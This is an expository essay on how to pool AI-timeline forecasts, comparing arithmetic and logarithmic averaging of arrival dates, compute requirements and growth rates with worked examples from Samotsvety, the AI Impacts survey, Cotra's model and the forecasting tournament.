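Converting an old forecast to new units doesn't update the judgment behind it. Samotsvety had previously published a 32% chance of arrival within 20 years, or by late 2042. Linear interpolation between the eight members' January 2023 answers gives an average of about 52% by 2042. The participants were nearly the same, and the earlier forecast can't have been more than a few months old. The members attributed the change to spending more time on the question, using the latest AI systems more and thinking more about how progress might go year by year. Adjusting the starting date could not have captured this change. Asking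 forecasters for new numbers, as Epoch AI did for its review, is better than converting old ones.

### Dates that have arrived or passed

At the start of 2032, the earlier of the two medians is zero years away. The geometric mean of zero and 40 is zero, so the pooled date is 2032 regardless of the other forecaster's median. A day later, the time remaining until the earlier median is negative and has no logarithm.

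This has already happened to the eight forecasts from 2023. Three of the 10% years were 2025, so nobody can pool that column logarithmically from a starting date in 2027. If the event hasn't happened by then, updating each forecast on that fact before pooling solves the problem. F4 gave 10% by 2025 and 26% by 2030, and a straight line between those answers puts about 16% of the probability before 2027. Removing that 16% and scaling the rest up to 100% moves F4's 10% point to late 2029. After this update every quantile falls after the starting date, although the straight line is an assumption F4 didn't make.

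A common alternative for data with zeros is to add a small constant to every value before taking logarithms and subtract it afterwards. With waiting times, adding c years is the same as moving the starting date back by c years. The size of the constant can greatly affect the pooled date. For waits of zero and 40 years from the start of 2032, adding a tenth of a year gives a pooled date of 2034, adding one year gives 2037, and adding ten gives 2044.

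Short waits are also sensitive to rounding. In January 2023, "by 2025" could mean just under two years or almost three, depending on whether the forecaster meant the beginning or the end of 2025. On a logarithmic scale, two years and three are as far apart as 100 and 150. Forecasters should therefore give the month as well as the year when some of the forecast dates are only a year or two away.

### A mean of 784,000 years

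Linear averaging of dates is free of all these difficulties, but it has a serious one of its own, which shows up in the AI Impacts survey of 2023. One question asked how many years it would take until machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski tabulated the answers of respondents who received fixed probabilities:

| Probability of full automation of labour | Mean wait, years | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
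|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 508,000 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 784,000 | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| 90% | 1,010,000 | 35 | 100 | 500 |

At each level, 85% of the answers were 500 years or less, but the mean was in the hundreds of thousands of years or more. In a panel of 1,000, a single answer of 784 million years would be enough to produce the mean wait for a 50% chance. For the similar question about tasks instead of occupations, the mean wait for a 50% chance was 1,310 years and the median was 20.

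Adamczewski explains that waiting times have a lower bound but no upper bound, so extremely large values inevitably dominate their arithmetic mean. An analyst could cap the answers, but the cap would then determine the result. If 1% of respondents are at the cap, raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 years adds 90 years to the mean. He decided against basing a headline figure on the geometric mean of odds with a similar limit, because the choice of limit is highly subjective and has a massive effect.

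The geometric mean of years handles very large answers well. If 999 people say 70 years and one says a billion, the arithmetic mean is about a million years and the geometric mean is 71. But Adamczewski found numerical and conceptual problems with it, similar to those he found with odds. At almost every date, many of the curves fitted to respondents' answers gave probabilities indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, which forced the geometric mean of the odds to the same extreme. The equivalent for years would be a wait of zero or infinity. If the one outlier said zero instead of a billion, the geometric mean would be zero, though an answer of one day would lower it only to 69.

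Infinite waits probably came mostly from the other half of the survey, which asked for probabilities at fixed dates. At least 15% of those respondents gave full automation a 0% chance within 50 years. Someone who answers 0% for 10, 20 and 50 years hasn't indicated when their probability would reach 50%, so any date for it comes from the curve the analyst fits. Averaging probabilities instead of years avoids the need for such a date from every respondent.

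The median was the only way Adamczewski could combine years. A few absurd answers can't move it far. It also gives the same curve whether it is taken across years or across probabilities, and with an odd number of forecasters it doesn't depend on the starting date.

He had "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean of probabilities, which earlier analyses had used. He called the mean a reasonable option and preferred the median only for its convenience. But the choice has large effects. For every milestone he compared, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it, so it was more concentrated. The mean of probabilities reaches 80% in 2110 for tasks and in 2843 for occupations. Combining the two questions, using more flexible fitted curves and taking the median gives an 80% year of 2103, earlier than either.

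The gap of seven centuries arises because a minority of respondents gave low probabilities to full automation even far into the future. The linear pool includes their share of the probability, but the median does not. Adamczewski found that the probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. When the clusters are nearly equal in size, a small change in who answers can also move the median from one to the other.

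### Two forecasters two years apart

The scale barely matters for some current forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

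In April 2026 those dates were about 2.25 and 4.25 years away. The arithmetic mean of the waits is 3.25 years, or mid-2029, and the geometric mean is 3.09 years, about two months sooner. If both men still gave the same dates at the start of 2028, the gap would widen only to between four and five months. Each man's revision was several times larger than that.

Their later forecasts differ much more in the upper tail. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the same milestone in mid-August:

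| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Linear result | Logarithmic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date | Nov 2027 | Jan 2030 | Jan 2029 | Dec 2028 | Oct 2028 |
| 90% date | Apr 2030 | Oct 2070 | Jan 2050 | 2050 | 2042 |

At the median, the longest wait is about three times the shortest, and the choice of scale again makes a difference of about two months. At the 90% level, the longest wait is about twelve times the shortest, and the difference is eight years. The three forecasts are fairly comparable because they predict the same milestone and all assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Each author also weighted three methods of predicting the date, based on AI's performance on long coding tasks, its effect on programmers' speed, and revenue. According to AI Futures Project, each forecast combined the results of these methods in a weighted mixture. That is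 a linear pool, so the choice of scale matters only if someone then averages the three authors' quantiles.

New evidence soon had a much larger effect than any choice of scale. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This is a different milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecasts mainly because of an outside estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his median for this milestone had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

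The choice of scale matters little when the forecast dates are close together. The logarithmic result can't be earlier than the earliest forecast, so for two equally weighted dates it comes before the arithmetic mean by at most half the gap between them. That limit is one year for dates two years apart, whatever the starting date, and about twenty years for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 90% dates from August.

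## Converting compute into dates before or after pooling

Converting a compute requirement into a date takes a forecast of how much compute developers will use each year. A panel can pool its requirements and convert the result, or convert each requirement and pool the dates. The order affects the pooled date only under some pooling rules, and the effect is larger when growth in compute is uneven.

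### The conversion formula

Suppose the largest training run today uses C₀ FLOP, and this amount grows by g orders of magnitude a year. After t years, the largest run uses C₀ × 10^(gt) FLOP. Setting that equal to a requirement F and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t = (log₁₀ F − log₁₀ C₀) / g.

The numerator is the number of orders of magnitude still to go. Forecasters A and B from the earlier example have median requirements of 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP. Suppose C₀ is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and compute grows fivefold a year, so g is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. A's median is 1.3 orders of magnitude above C₀ and takes 1.9 years to reach, while B's is 7.3 above and takes 10.4 years. The two waits average 6.2 years. Averaging the logarithms of the two medians gives 10³¹ FLOP, which is 4.3 orders of magnitude above C₀ and also takes 6.2 years to reach.

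The two results agree because the waiting time is a straight-line function of log F, so a linear average of log F corresponds to a linear average of the waiting times. This is true at every probability level and for any weights, provided everyone uses the same C₀ and g.

Averaging the requirements in FLOP gives 5 × 10³³, which takes 10.0 years to reach. This is five months, or one doubling of compute, before B's date. Averaging the logarithms of the waits gives 4.4 years, which matches neither of the usual averages of compute. It is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the orders of magnitude still to go, 1.3 and 7.3, which is 3.1 orders, or a requirement of 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Under steady growth, an analyst who averages the logarithms of both requirements and waiting times therefore applies two different rules to the same beliefs.

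### The largest runs today

The figures for C₀ and g come from Epoch AI, whose September 2026 summary still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimated growth at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. B's wait is 12.1 years at fourfold growth and 9.4 years at sixfold.

This value of C₀ is probably out of date. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, a RAND Forecasting Initiative question on whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027, gave the same figure for Grok 4 in September 2025. A year of fivefold growth would have raised the record to 2.5 × 10²⁷. Outside estimates for newer models fall between those two figures. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, based on 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at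 40% of their top speed. Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026. Both are inferences from power and chip counts. Epoch AI's own figures for closed models can be rough too, since it estimates compute from benchmark scores when a developer discloses too little.

With C₀ at 1.3 × 10²⁷, every wait is seven months shorter. Averaging the dates or the logarithms of FLOP then gives 5.6 years. Averaging the logarithms of the waits gives 3.5 years, down from 4.4. This drop is larger than seven months because seven months is a large part of A's wait.

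Training compute at the frontier also grows unevenly. GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this partly to competition, which left OpenAI little time to scale up the later stages of training on a larger model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points to a shortage of chips. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work.

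These compute figures exclude algorithmic progress. If better algorithms cut the requirement by a orders of magnitude a year, the denominator in the formula becomes g + a. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute, which combines growth in compute with algorithmic progress, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the waits for A and B would be 1.3 and 7.3 years, which average 4.3. Averaging log FLOP also gives 4.3, because the wait is still linear in log FLOP as long as everyone uses the same a. The requirement and C₀ must also refer to algorithms of the same year.

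Researchers disagree about the size of a. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* proposes that the compute needed to match what earlier models could do falls much faster than the usual estimate of threefold per year. One commenter agrees that threefold is too low for this kind of progress but thinks the new estimate is too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. A and B are forecasting something no model has done yet, so the catch-up rate may not apply to their forecasts.

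### When growth slows

Several projections show growth in training compute slowing within a few years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply a slowdown from about 2028. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and the end of that trend could slow growth after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that compute will grow an average of 2.5-fold a year over the coming decade, or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Nesov's projections imply growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year from 2026 to 2028 and 0.35 from 2028 to 2031.

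Suppose instead that growth continues at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for five years and then drops to 0.2. The largest run reaches 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP before the slowdown. A's wait is still 1.9 years, but B's rises from 10.4 to 24.0. The table gives the pooled waits in years. The linear pool uses the same standard deviations as before, 2 orders of magnitude for A and 3 for B.

| What is pooled | Steady growth | Growth slows after five years |
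|---|---|---|
| Dates, on a linear scale | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| Requirements, on a logarithmic scale | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Requirements, on a linear scale | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Waits, on a logarithmic scale | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Probabilities (linear pool) | 5.3 | 6.0 |

Averaging dates now gives a result almost four years later than averaging log FLOP. Each order of magnitude takes 1.4 years before the slowdown and five years after it. B's requirement includes 3.8 orders of magnitude at the slower pace and A's includes none, so the average date reflects 1.9 of them. The pooled requirement of 10³¹ FLOP includes only 0.8.

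An analyst who publishes both a pooled requirement and a pooled date could therefore contradict themselves. At the pooled date, 12.9 years from now, the largest run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, six times the pooled requirement.

The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. For two equally weighted forecasters, if growth falls from g to h at a point between their two requirements, the gap in years is

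½ · d · (1/h − 1/g),

where d is the number of orders of magnitude from that point to the nearer requirement. In the example d is 2.2, and the formula gives 3.9 years. If growth fell only to 0.4 orders a year, the gap would be 1.2 years. If we use Nesov's projections and extend the last growth rate indefinitely, the gap is only about two months, because growth slows soon after compute passes A's requirement. A slowdown that comes before both requirements, or after both, creates no gap at all.

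Accelerating growth has the opposite effect. If growth doubled after five years to 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, perhaps because AI had begun to speed up chip design, averaging the dates would give 4.8 years and averaging log FLOP would give 5.6 years.

### Conversions that everyone shares

When all forecasters expect the same growth in compute, converting requirements into dates is a change of scale, so the linear pool gives the same answer in either order, however unevenly compute grows. If C(t) is the compute of the largest run after t years, and it never falls, the wait T is at most t exactly when the requirement F is at most C(t):

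P(T ≤ t) = P(F ≤ C(t)).

For example, the largest run after five years uses 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A gives an 86% chance that this is enough and B gives 10%, so the pooled chance is 48%, whether we treat it as a forecast about compute or about dates.

The forecasters can be uncertain about growth, as long as they share the same probability distribution over growth paths and each treats the path as independent of the compute requirement. Each forecaster's date forecast is then a weighted average over paths, and the pool is a weighted average over forecasters, so taking the two averages in either order gives the same result.

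### When each forecaster has their own growth rate

People who disagree about the requirement will often disagree about growth too. If A expects growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and B expects 1.0, their waits are 3.3 and 7.3 years, and the average is 5.3. If A instead expects 1.0 and B expects 0.4, their waits are 1.3 and 18.3 years, and the average is 9.8.

Pooling the inputs separately can't distinguish these two panels. In both, the average growth rate is 0.7 and the average of the log requirements is 31, so the pooled inputs give 6.1 years each time. The lost information is who held which pair of beliefs. The average wait is

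average(D) × average(1/g) + covariance(D, 1/g),

where D is the number of orders still to go and 1/g is the number of years per order. The first term is 4.3 × 1.75, or 7.5 years, for both panels. The covariance is −2.25 years when the forecaster with the high requirement expects fast growth, and +2.25 when that forecaster expects slow growth.

Even without covariance, averaging the growth rates gives too short a wait. If both forecasters accepted a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, their growth rates would give waits of 10.8 and 4.3 years, an average of 7.5. The growth rate that gives a 7.5-year wait is 0.57, the harmonic mean of 0.4 and 1.0.

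The order of converting and pooling now affects the linear pool too, because C(t) differs between forecasters. When B expects faster growth than A, A gives a 91% chance that compute will be sufficient within ten years and B gives 82%, so pooling their dates gives 86%. If their growth rates are swapped, pooling their dates gives 57%. Pooling the requirements first and converting them at the average growth rate gives 73% in both cases.

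Links of this kind occur in real forecasts. Cotra set a separate pace of algorithmic progress for each of her anchors. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives her halving times for the requirement as 2 to 3.5 years. Cotra reasoned that if the requirement is already very low, as the lifetime anchor implies, there is less room to reduce it further. Low requirements therefore go with slow progress, as in the first of the two panels. Pooling her requirements and rates separately would make progress too fast for the low anchors and too slow for the high ones.

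The remedy is to keep each forecaster's inputs together. A simulation can do this by picking a forecaster at random according to the weights, drawing both the compute requirement and the growth path from that person's forecast, and calculating the date. Repeating this many times gives the linear pool of the forecasters' dates and preserves the links between each forecaster's inputs.

### Requirements below current compute

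If a requirement is lower than C₀, the formula gives a date in the past. With C₀ at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 26% of A's probability and under 1% of B's lie below it. A's 10% quantile, 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, converts to a date 1.8 years ago. If C₀ is really 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, A's share below it rises to 33%.

Averaging dates on a linear scale hides the problem. B's 10% quantile is 4.9 years away, and averaging it with A's gives 1.6 years from now, which looks reasonable even though A's date is in the past and so impossible as a forecast. Averaging the logarithms of the waits again fails, because A's wait is negative and has no real logarithm.

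How to correct the forecast depends on why nobody has built the system yet. If current compute is too little, the forecaster should remove the probability on requirements that current compute already meets and scale the rest up to 100%. This raises A's median wait from 1.9 to 2.8 years, and the average of A's and B's medians from 6.2 to 6.6 years.

There may be enough compute but something else missing. Hadshar reports that Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years because datasets, robustness testing or regulatory compliance could hold it up. In that case the low requirements are still possible, and their wait for compute is zero. A's median stays at 1.9 years, but it is no longer a forecast of arrival, which requires a separate estimate of the further delay. The linear pool can represent this directly, as a 13% chance that there is already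 enough compute.

### The tournament's forecasts in Cotra's model

The best-documented case of pooling inputs separately is Hadshar's, who put superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model and left the distribution for the compute requirement unchanged. The medians came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about the price of computation, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training image classifiers. Hadshar took the median answer of the 31 or 32 superforecasters to each question and derived growth rates from the medians for different years.

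| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for the requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

Multiplying the price and spending figures gives an implied C₀ of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the superforecasters and 3.8 × 10²⁷ for Cotra. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ lies between them. The growth rates look worse in hindsight. The superforecasters' halving and doubling times imply that the compute of the largest run grows by about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, and Cotra's imply 0.24, while Epoch AI estimates 0.7 for the years since 2020. The forecasts cover decades, so growth could still slow towards these rates, but Hadshar noted in 2023 that the superforecasters'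 spending figure for 2024 was already too low.

The superforecasters' inputs lower the chance that enough compute will be attainable from 8% to 3% by 2030, from about 46% to 20% by 2050, and from 78% to 60% by 2100. Slower spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input. Hadshar puts the resulting median date at about 2090 in one write-up and about 2080 in another. The later date fits the published probabilities better, since a straight line between 35% in 2070 and 60% in 2100 reaches 50% in 2088.

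Taking the median of each input separately may have lost some of the links between them. Several arguments the teams recorded link one question to another, such as the claim that falling compute prices and better algorithms would offset the growth of models and so hold spending down. A forecaster who believed this would forecast fast price declines and slow growth in spending. But the median forecasts for prices and spending can come from different people, so together they may describe a future that none of the superforecasters expected.

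The same problem affects the range around the result. Hadshar built an "aggressive" case from the low end of the group's forecasts for prices and the high end for spending and efficiency, and a "conservative" case from the opposite ends. These give 32% and 7% by 2050, which she treats as the ends of a 90% interval. That would be right if the three inputs always moved together. If they were independent, the chance of all three being at least as favourable as in the aggressive case would be 1 in 8,000, and the 90% interval would be much narrower. Given the argument about prices and spending, some of the inputs may even move in opposite directions.

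The model's output also differs from the superforecasters' own view of when transformative AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability that it would arrive by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gave about 35%. The survey used a different definition, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, but Hadshar also thinks the forecasters would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. She adds that the model is very sensitive to the distribution of compute requirements, and that with a low enough requirement, even the slow growth rates the forecasters predicted would be consistent with very early dates.

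A second exercise gives some idea of how much the fixed parts matter. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts the tournament's forecasts for spending and efficiency into a 2023 Epoch AI model, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws (observed relations between compute and performance) instead of from biology. The superforecasters' inputs gave a median of 2065, the tournament experts' gave 2052, and Epoch AI's defaults gave 2036. The superforecasters' result is about 25 years earlier than in Cotra's model, although the same people supplied the forecasts. Part of the difference may be due to hardware prices, which Epoch AI's model takes from its own projections and not from the tournament.

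## Reasons for choosing one scale over another

Anyone who averages quantiles needs a reason for averaging years or FLOP directly rather than their logarithms, or vice versa. People have based their arguments on measurement theory, the errors forecasters make, the shape of their distributions, how the result will be used, robustness to outlying answers, and how to represent ignorance. Several of these arguments are much weaker for dates than for compute.

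### Meaningful averages

Dietrich and List's argument that an average means little on an arbitrary scale belongs to measurement theory. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, only the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Calendar years are on an interval scale, since a calendar could start from a different year. On a ratio scale, zero has a fixed meaning and only the unit is arbitrary. FLOP are on a ratio scale, and so are waiting times once everyone accepts the starting date.

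Geometric means need a ratio scale. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021), a paper on testing search engines, compares some temperatures in Paris and Rome. Paris has the higher geometric mean in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27), but Rome has the higher one when the same temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit (48.17 against 46.74). This can't happen on a ratio scale, where a change of unit multiplies both geometric means by the same constant.

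FLOP and waiting times pass the test with either mean. In petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP), A's and B's medians are 10¹³ and 10¹⁹. Their arithmetic mean is 5 × 10¹⁸ and their geometric mean is 10¹⁶, which convert back to the same 5 × 10³³ and 10³¹ FLOP as before. In months, Ana's and Ben's medians are 60 and 540. Their arithmetic mean is 300 and their geometric mean is 180, which are still 25 and 15 years. The argument therefore counts against taking logarithms of calendar years, as Samotsvety did, but gives no reason to prefer either scale for FLOP or waiting times.

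Calendar years form an interval scale, but that alone doesn't require pooling them with an arithmetic mean. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) shows that a rule must be a weighted arithmetic mean if it meets three conditions: raising an estimate never lowers the result, the result doesn't depend on which interval scale people use, and pooling sums of estimates gives the sum of the pooled estimates. Without the condition about sums, other rules are possible. With two forecasters, for example, a rule could always give 75% of the weight to the earlier date. This rule gives the same date on any calendar. For forecasts of 2032 and 2072, that date is 2042, which is also the result of taking the geometric mean of the waits from 2027.

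The geometric mean is the right choice if each forecaster uses a different unit and nobody can convert between them. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) considers this case, in which the only meaningful rules multiply powers of the estimates. If the rule must also return x whenever everyone says x, it has to be a weighted geometric mean. Compute estimates sometimes come close to this case. Suppose that A counts FLOP with the algorithms of 2020 and B with those of 2025, and that nobody knows the conversion factor k. Converting B's figure multiplies the geometric mean by √k, whatever the figures are, so the ranking of two panels with the same mix of baselines doesn't depend on k. If the panels are pooled with arithmetic means, their ranking can change with k. But even the geometric mean is of little use as a forecast until someone estimates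 k.

*On the possible merging functions* (1989) explored many combinations of scale types and other conditions, such as treating all judges alike. The arithmetic mean is the only rule that meets the conditions in many of these combinations, and the geometric mean is the only one in even more. But that count depends on which combinations the theorists considered, so it isn't evidence for using geometric means in AI forecasting.

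One objection is that the zero of a waiting time, the date of the survey, may be arbitrary. *What is a Ratio Scale?* requires an origin that comes from theory and not from the current data. "Twice as high" makes sense for mountains measured from sea level but not from the average of a sample. The survey date is somewhat like sea level, because no forecaster can place a future event before it. But nothing about AI development begins on that day, and the next survey will have another date.

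A more basic objection is that the theory doesn't specify whether FLOP and the logarithm of FLOP are equally legitimate scales. If they are, neither average is meaningful, and the estimates can be pooled only by rules that depend on their order, such as the median. One reply is that amounts of FLOP, like numbers of years, can be meaningfully added. Two training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP use 2 × 10²⁷ together, whereas adding their logarithms gives 54, which is not the logarithm of that total. This is a good reason to measure compute in FLOP. It is a weaker reason to average opinions in FLOP, because forecasters A and B are estimating the same quantity, and the sum of their estimates isn't an amount of compute that anyone will use.

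### Errors by a factor

Galton made the case for logarithms in 1879 in *The Geometric Mean, in Vital and Social Statistics*, where he rejected the assumption that errors above and below the truth are equally probable. In his example, as reprinted in *Natural Inheritance*, someone trying to match a grey that contains 8 portions of white is as likely to choose one with 16 portions as one with 4. If two equally good judges say 4 and 16, the most probable value is therefore their geometric mean, 8, not their arithmetic mean, 10.

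A commenter on Samotsvety's 2023 forecasts applied the same idea to arrival dates. The commenter expected forecasters to be as likely to give double the right number of years as half of it, which would justify taking the geometric mean of the waits at each probability level. The eight forecasts also looked roughly straight when plotted against the logarithm of the years after 2022. The commenter's line adds 50 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the wait, and gives 2025, 2042 and 2148 for the 10%, 50% and 90% years. The 90% year is close to the 2143 from the geometric mean of waits, and 16 years earlier than the group's own average. The line can't hold for long waits, since it passes 100% in about 2222.

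Berger and Casella (1991), in *Deriving Generalized Means as Least Squares and Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, give the formal version. Suppose the estimates x₁ to xₙ are independent draws from a lognormal distribution whose median is the true value θ. Apart from terms that don't involve θ, the logarithm of their likelihood is

−[ (ln x₁ − ln θ)² + … + (ln xₙ − ln θ)² ] / 2s²,

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms. This is largest when ln θ is the average of the ln xᵢ, so the best-supported value of θ is the geometric mean. If the errors follow a bell curve in the original units, the same reasoning leads to the arithmetic mean. With another distribution, the inverted gamma, it leads to the harmonic mean.

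Studies of crowds give the lognormal assumption some support. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (2020) discusses people's guesses at quantities such as the length of the Swiss border. The guesses are roughly lognormal, and their arithmetic mean is much larger than most of them. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, for example, the arithmetic mean exceeds about 87% of the guesses. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020) adds the psychological reason that people represent numbers logarithmically. Its experimenters therefore showed participants the geometric mean of other people's estimates.

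Another reason to use a logarithmic scale for compute is that forecasters multiply several uncertain factors to estimate it. If their estimates of the brain's speed and the number of parameters are each wrong by some factor, those factors multiply, so the errors add in logarithms. The sum of many small independent errors tends to follow a bell curve, so the product tends to be lognormal.

Averaging logarithms also keeps a product consistent with its factors. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. The average productivity multiplied by the average number of workers is 3,090 billion euros, but the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. Medians are inconsistent too, at 2,756 and 2,900 billion. The geometric means agree, at about 3,004 billion. This consistency holds for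 single estimates, and for medians when the factors are independent and lognormal, but not for 90% quantiles, because two independent factors rarely both come out that high.

#### When the errors are skewed or shared

All of this assumes that the errors cancel. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the conditions for Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate of something nobody can easily look up. The errors in the logarithms must average zero and be uncorrelated between people. If each person's error has a standard deviation of σ, the team's is then σ/√N, or 0.35σ for eight people.

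AI forecasters read the same papers and extrapolate the same trends, so they probably share errors. If every pair of forecasters' errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² · [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/N ].

If forecasters' errors each have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the error of an average of eight forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.75σ, and averaging a thousand only lowers it to 0.71σ. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias on either scale. If every forecaster predicts a third of the true wait, the arithmetic and geometric means are both a third of it too.

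Correlated errors can also change the best estimate within one scale. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a pooling model that allows for dependence and is reasonably tractable when the distributions are normal. Suppose A's and B's medians are unbiased on the logarithmic scale, with normal errors of 2 and 3 orders of magnitude. The weighted average with the smallest error is 10²⁹·⁸ FLOP if the errors are independent and 10²⁸·⁹ if their correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 10²⁶·⁶, below both medians, because B's weight is negative. If A and B share most of their error and B's is larger, the truth probably lies on the far side of A from B. Anyone using the model still has to choose the scale on which the errors are normal.

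The errors might be skewed even in logarithms. In *On Power Transformations to Symmetry*, Hinkley (1974) studied how to choose a power that makes data symmetric, and his examples included exponential variables. An exponential distribution has a long upper tail in years, but its logarithm has a long lower tail, so taking logarithms overcorrects. Raising the values to a power of about 0.3 puts the 10% and 90% quantiles at equal distances from the median. Averaging Ana's and Ben's medians on that scale gives about 18 years.

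Samotsvety's medians show how hard it is to find the right scale from a small panel. Counted from 2023, the eight waits have a median of 15 years, an arithmetic mean of 18.4, a geometric mean of 16.9 and a harmonic mean of 15.8. If the logarithms were symmetric, the geometric mean would be near 15. The two latest forecasts pull even the harmonic mean above the median, so the answers are skewed on the linear, logarithmic and reciprocal scales. Eight answers are too few to prove much, and in any case they show how much the forecasters disagree, not how far they are from the truth.

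When compute grows at a constant percentage rate, the wait is a linear function of the logarithm of the FLOP required, so symmetric errors in that logarithm produce symmetric errors in years. Forecasters who derive dates from compute therefore can't also be as likely to double the wait as to halve it. This makes the argument from errors fairly good for compute requirements and weaker for dates. Galton himself conceded in *Natural Inheritance* that the ordinary law of error fits social facts well enough to be "very serviceable".

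### Keeping the shape

If all the forecasters give bell curves that differ only in centre and width, it seems natural for the group's forecast to be a bell curve too. Quantile averaging guarantees this. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022) credits the result to a 1980 paper by Thomas and Ross. Genest based his characterisation of quantile averaging on this property.

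The proof takes one line. In a location-scale family, every distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of a standard one, so forecaster i's quantile function is

Qᵢ(p) = μᵢ + σᵢ · Q₀(p),

where μᵢ is the shift, σᵢ the stretch and Q₀ the standard quantile function. The weighted average of such functions has the same form, with the average shift and the average stretch.

The argument favours the scale on which averaging quantiles preserves the shape of the forecasts' distributions. Averaging quantiles in years keeps normal distributions of arrival dates normal. Averaging them in logarithms keeps lognormal distributions of compute lognormal, which is why A and B's log-scale pool was also lognormal. Averaging lognormals in FLOP usually produces a distribution that is not lognormal, unless they all have the same standard deviation in logarithms. In that case they differ only by a constant factor,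 and the average is lognormal on either scale.

Exponential waits keep their shape on both scales. They describe an event that is equally likely in every year, given that it hasn't happened yet. An exponential with a mean wait of m years has the quantile function

Q(p) = −m · ln(1 − p).

When every forecaster's wait is exponential, averaging the quantiles in years gives an exponential whose mean is the arithmetic mean of the forecasters' mean waits. Averaging them in logarithms gives an exponential with the geometric mean instead. If the mean waits are 10 and 90 years, the pooled mean is 50 years on the linear scale and 30 on the logarithmic one. Averaging the rates also gives an exponential, with a mean of 18 years. Because the pool is exponential in all three cases, its shape is no reason to prefer one scale, even though the pooled means differ by a factor of almost three.

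These exponentials also give a good reason not to preserve the shape. Suppose the yearly chance of arrival is constant, but one forecaster thinks it is about 10% and the other about 1.1%. The longer the event fails to arrive, the more likely it is that the second forecaster is right, so the group should lower its estimate of the yearly chance as time passes. The linear pool does this, with a yearly rate that starts at 5.6% and falls to 2.4% after 20 years without arrival and to 1.2% after 50. An exponential pool keeps the same rate however long the wait.

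Forecasts can disagree without resting on rival theories. Schulz and Lerch pool forecasts from neural networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start and order their training, so two humps in the pooled forecast would reflect only those random numbers. The same is true of two people who multiply the same factors and get slightly different answers: their disagreement isn't between theories. Cotra's anchors are rival theories, so the shape of the pooled forecast is a poor reason to average their quantiles on any scale.

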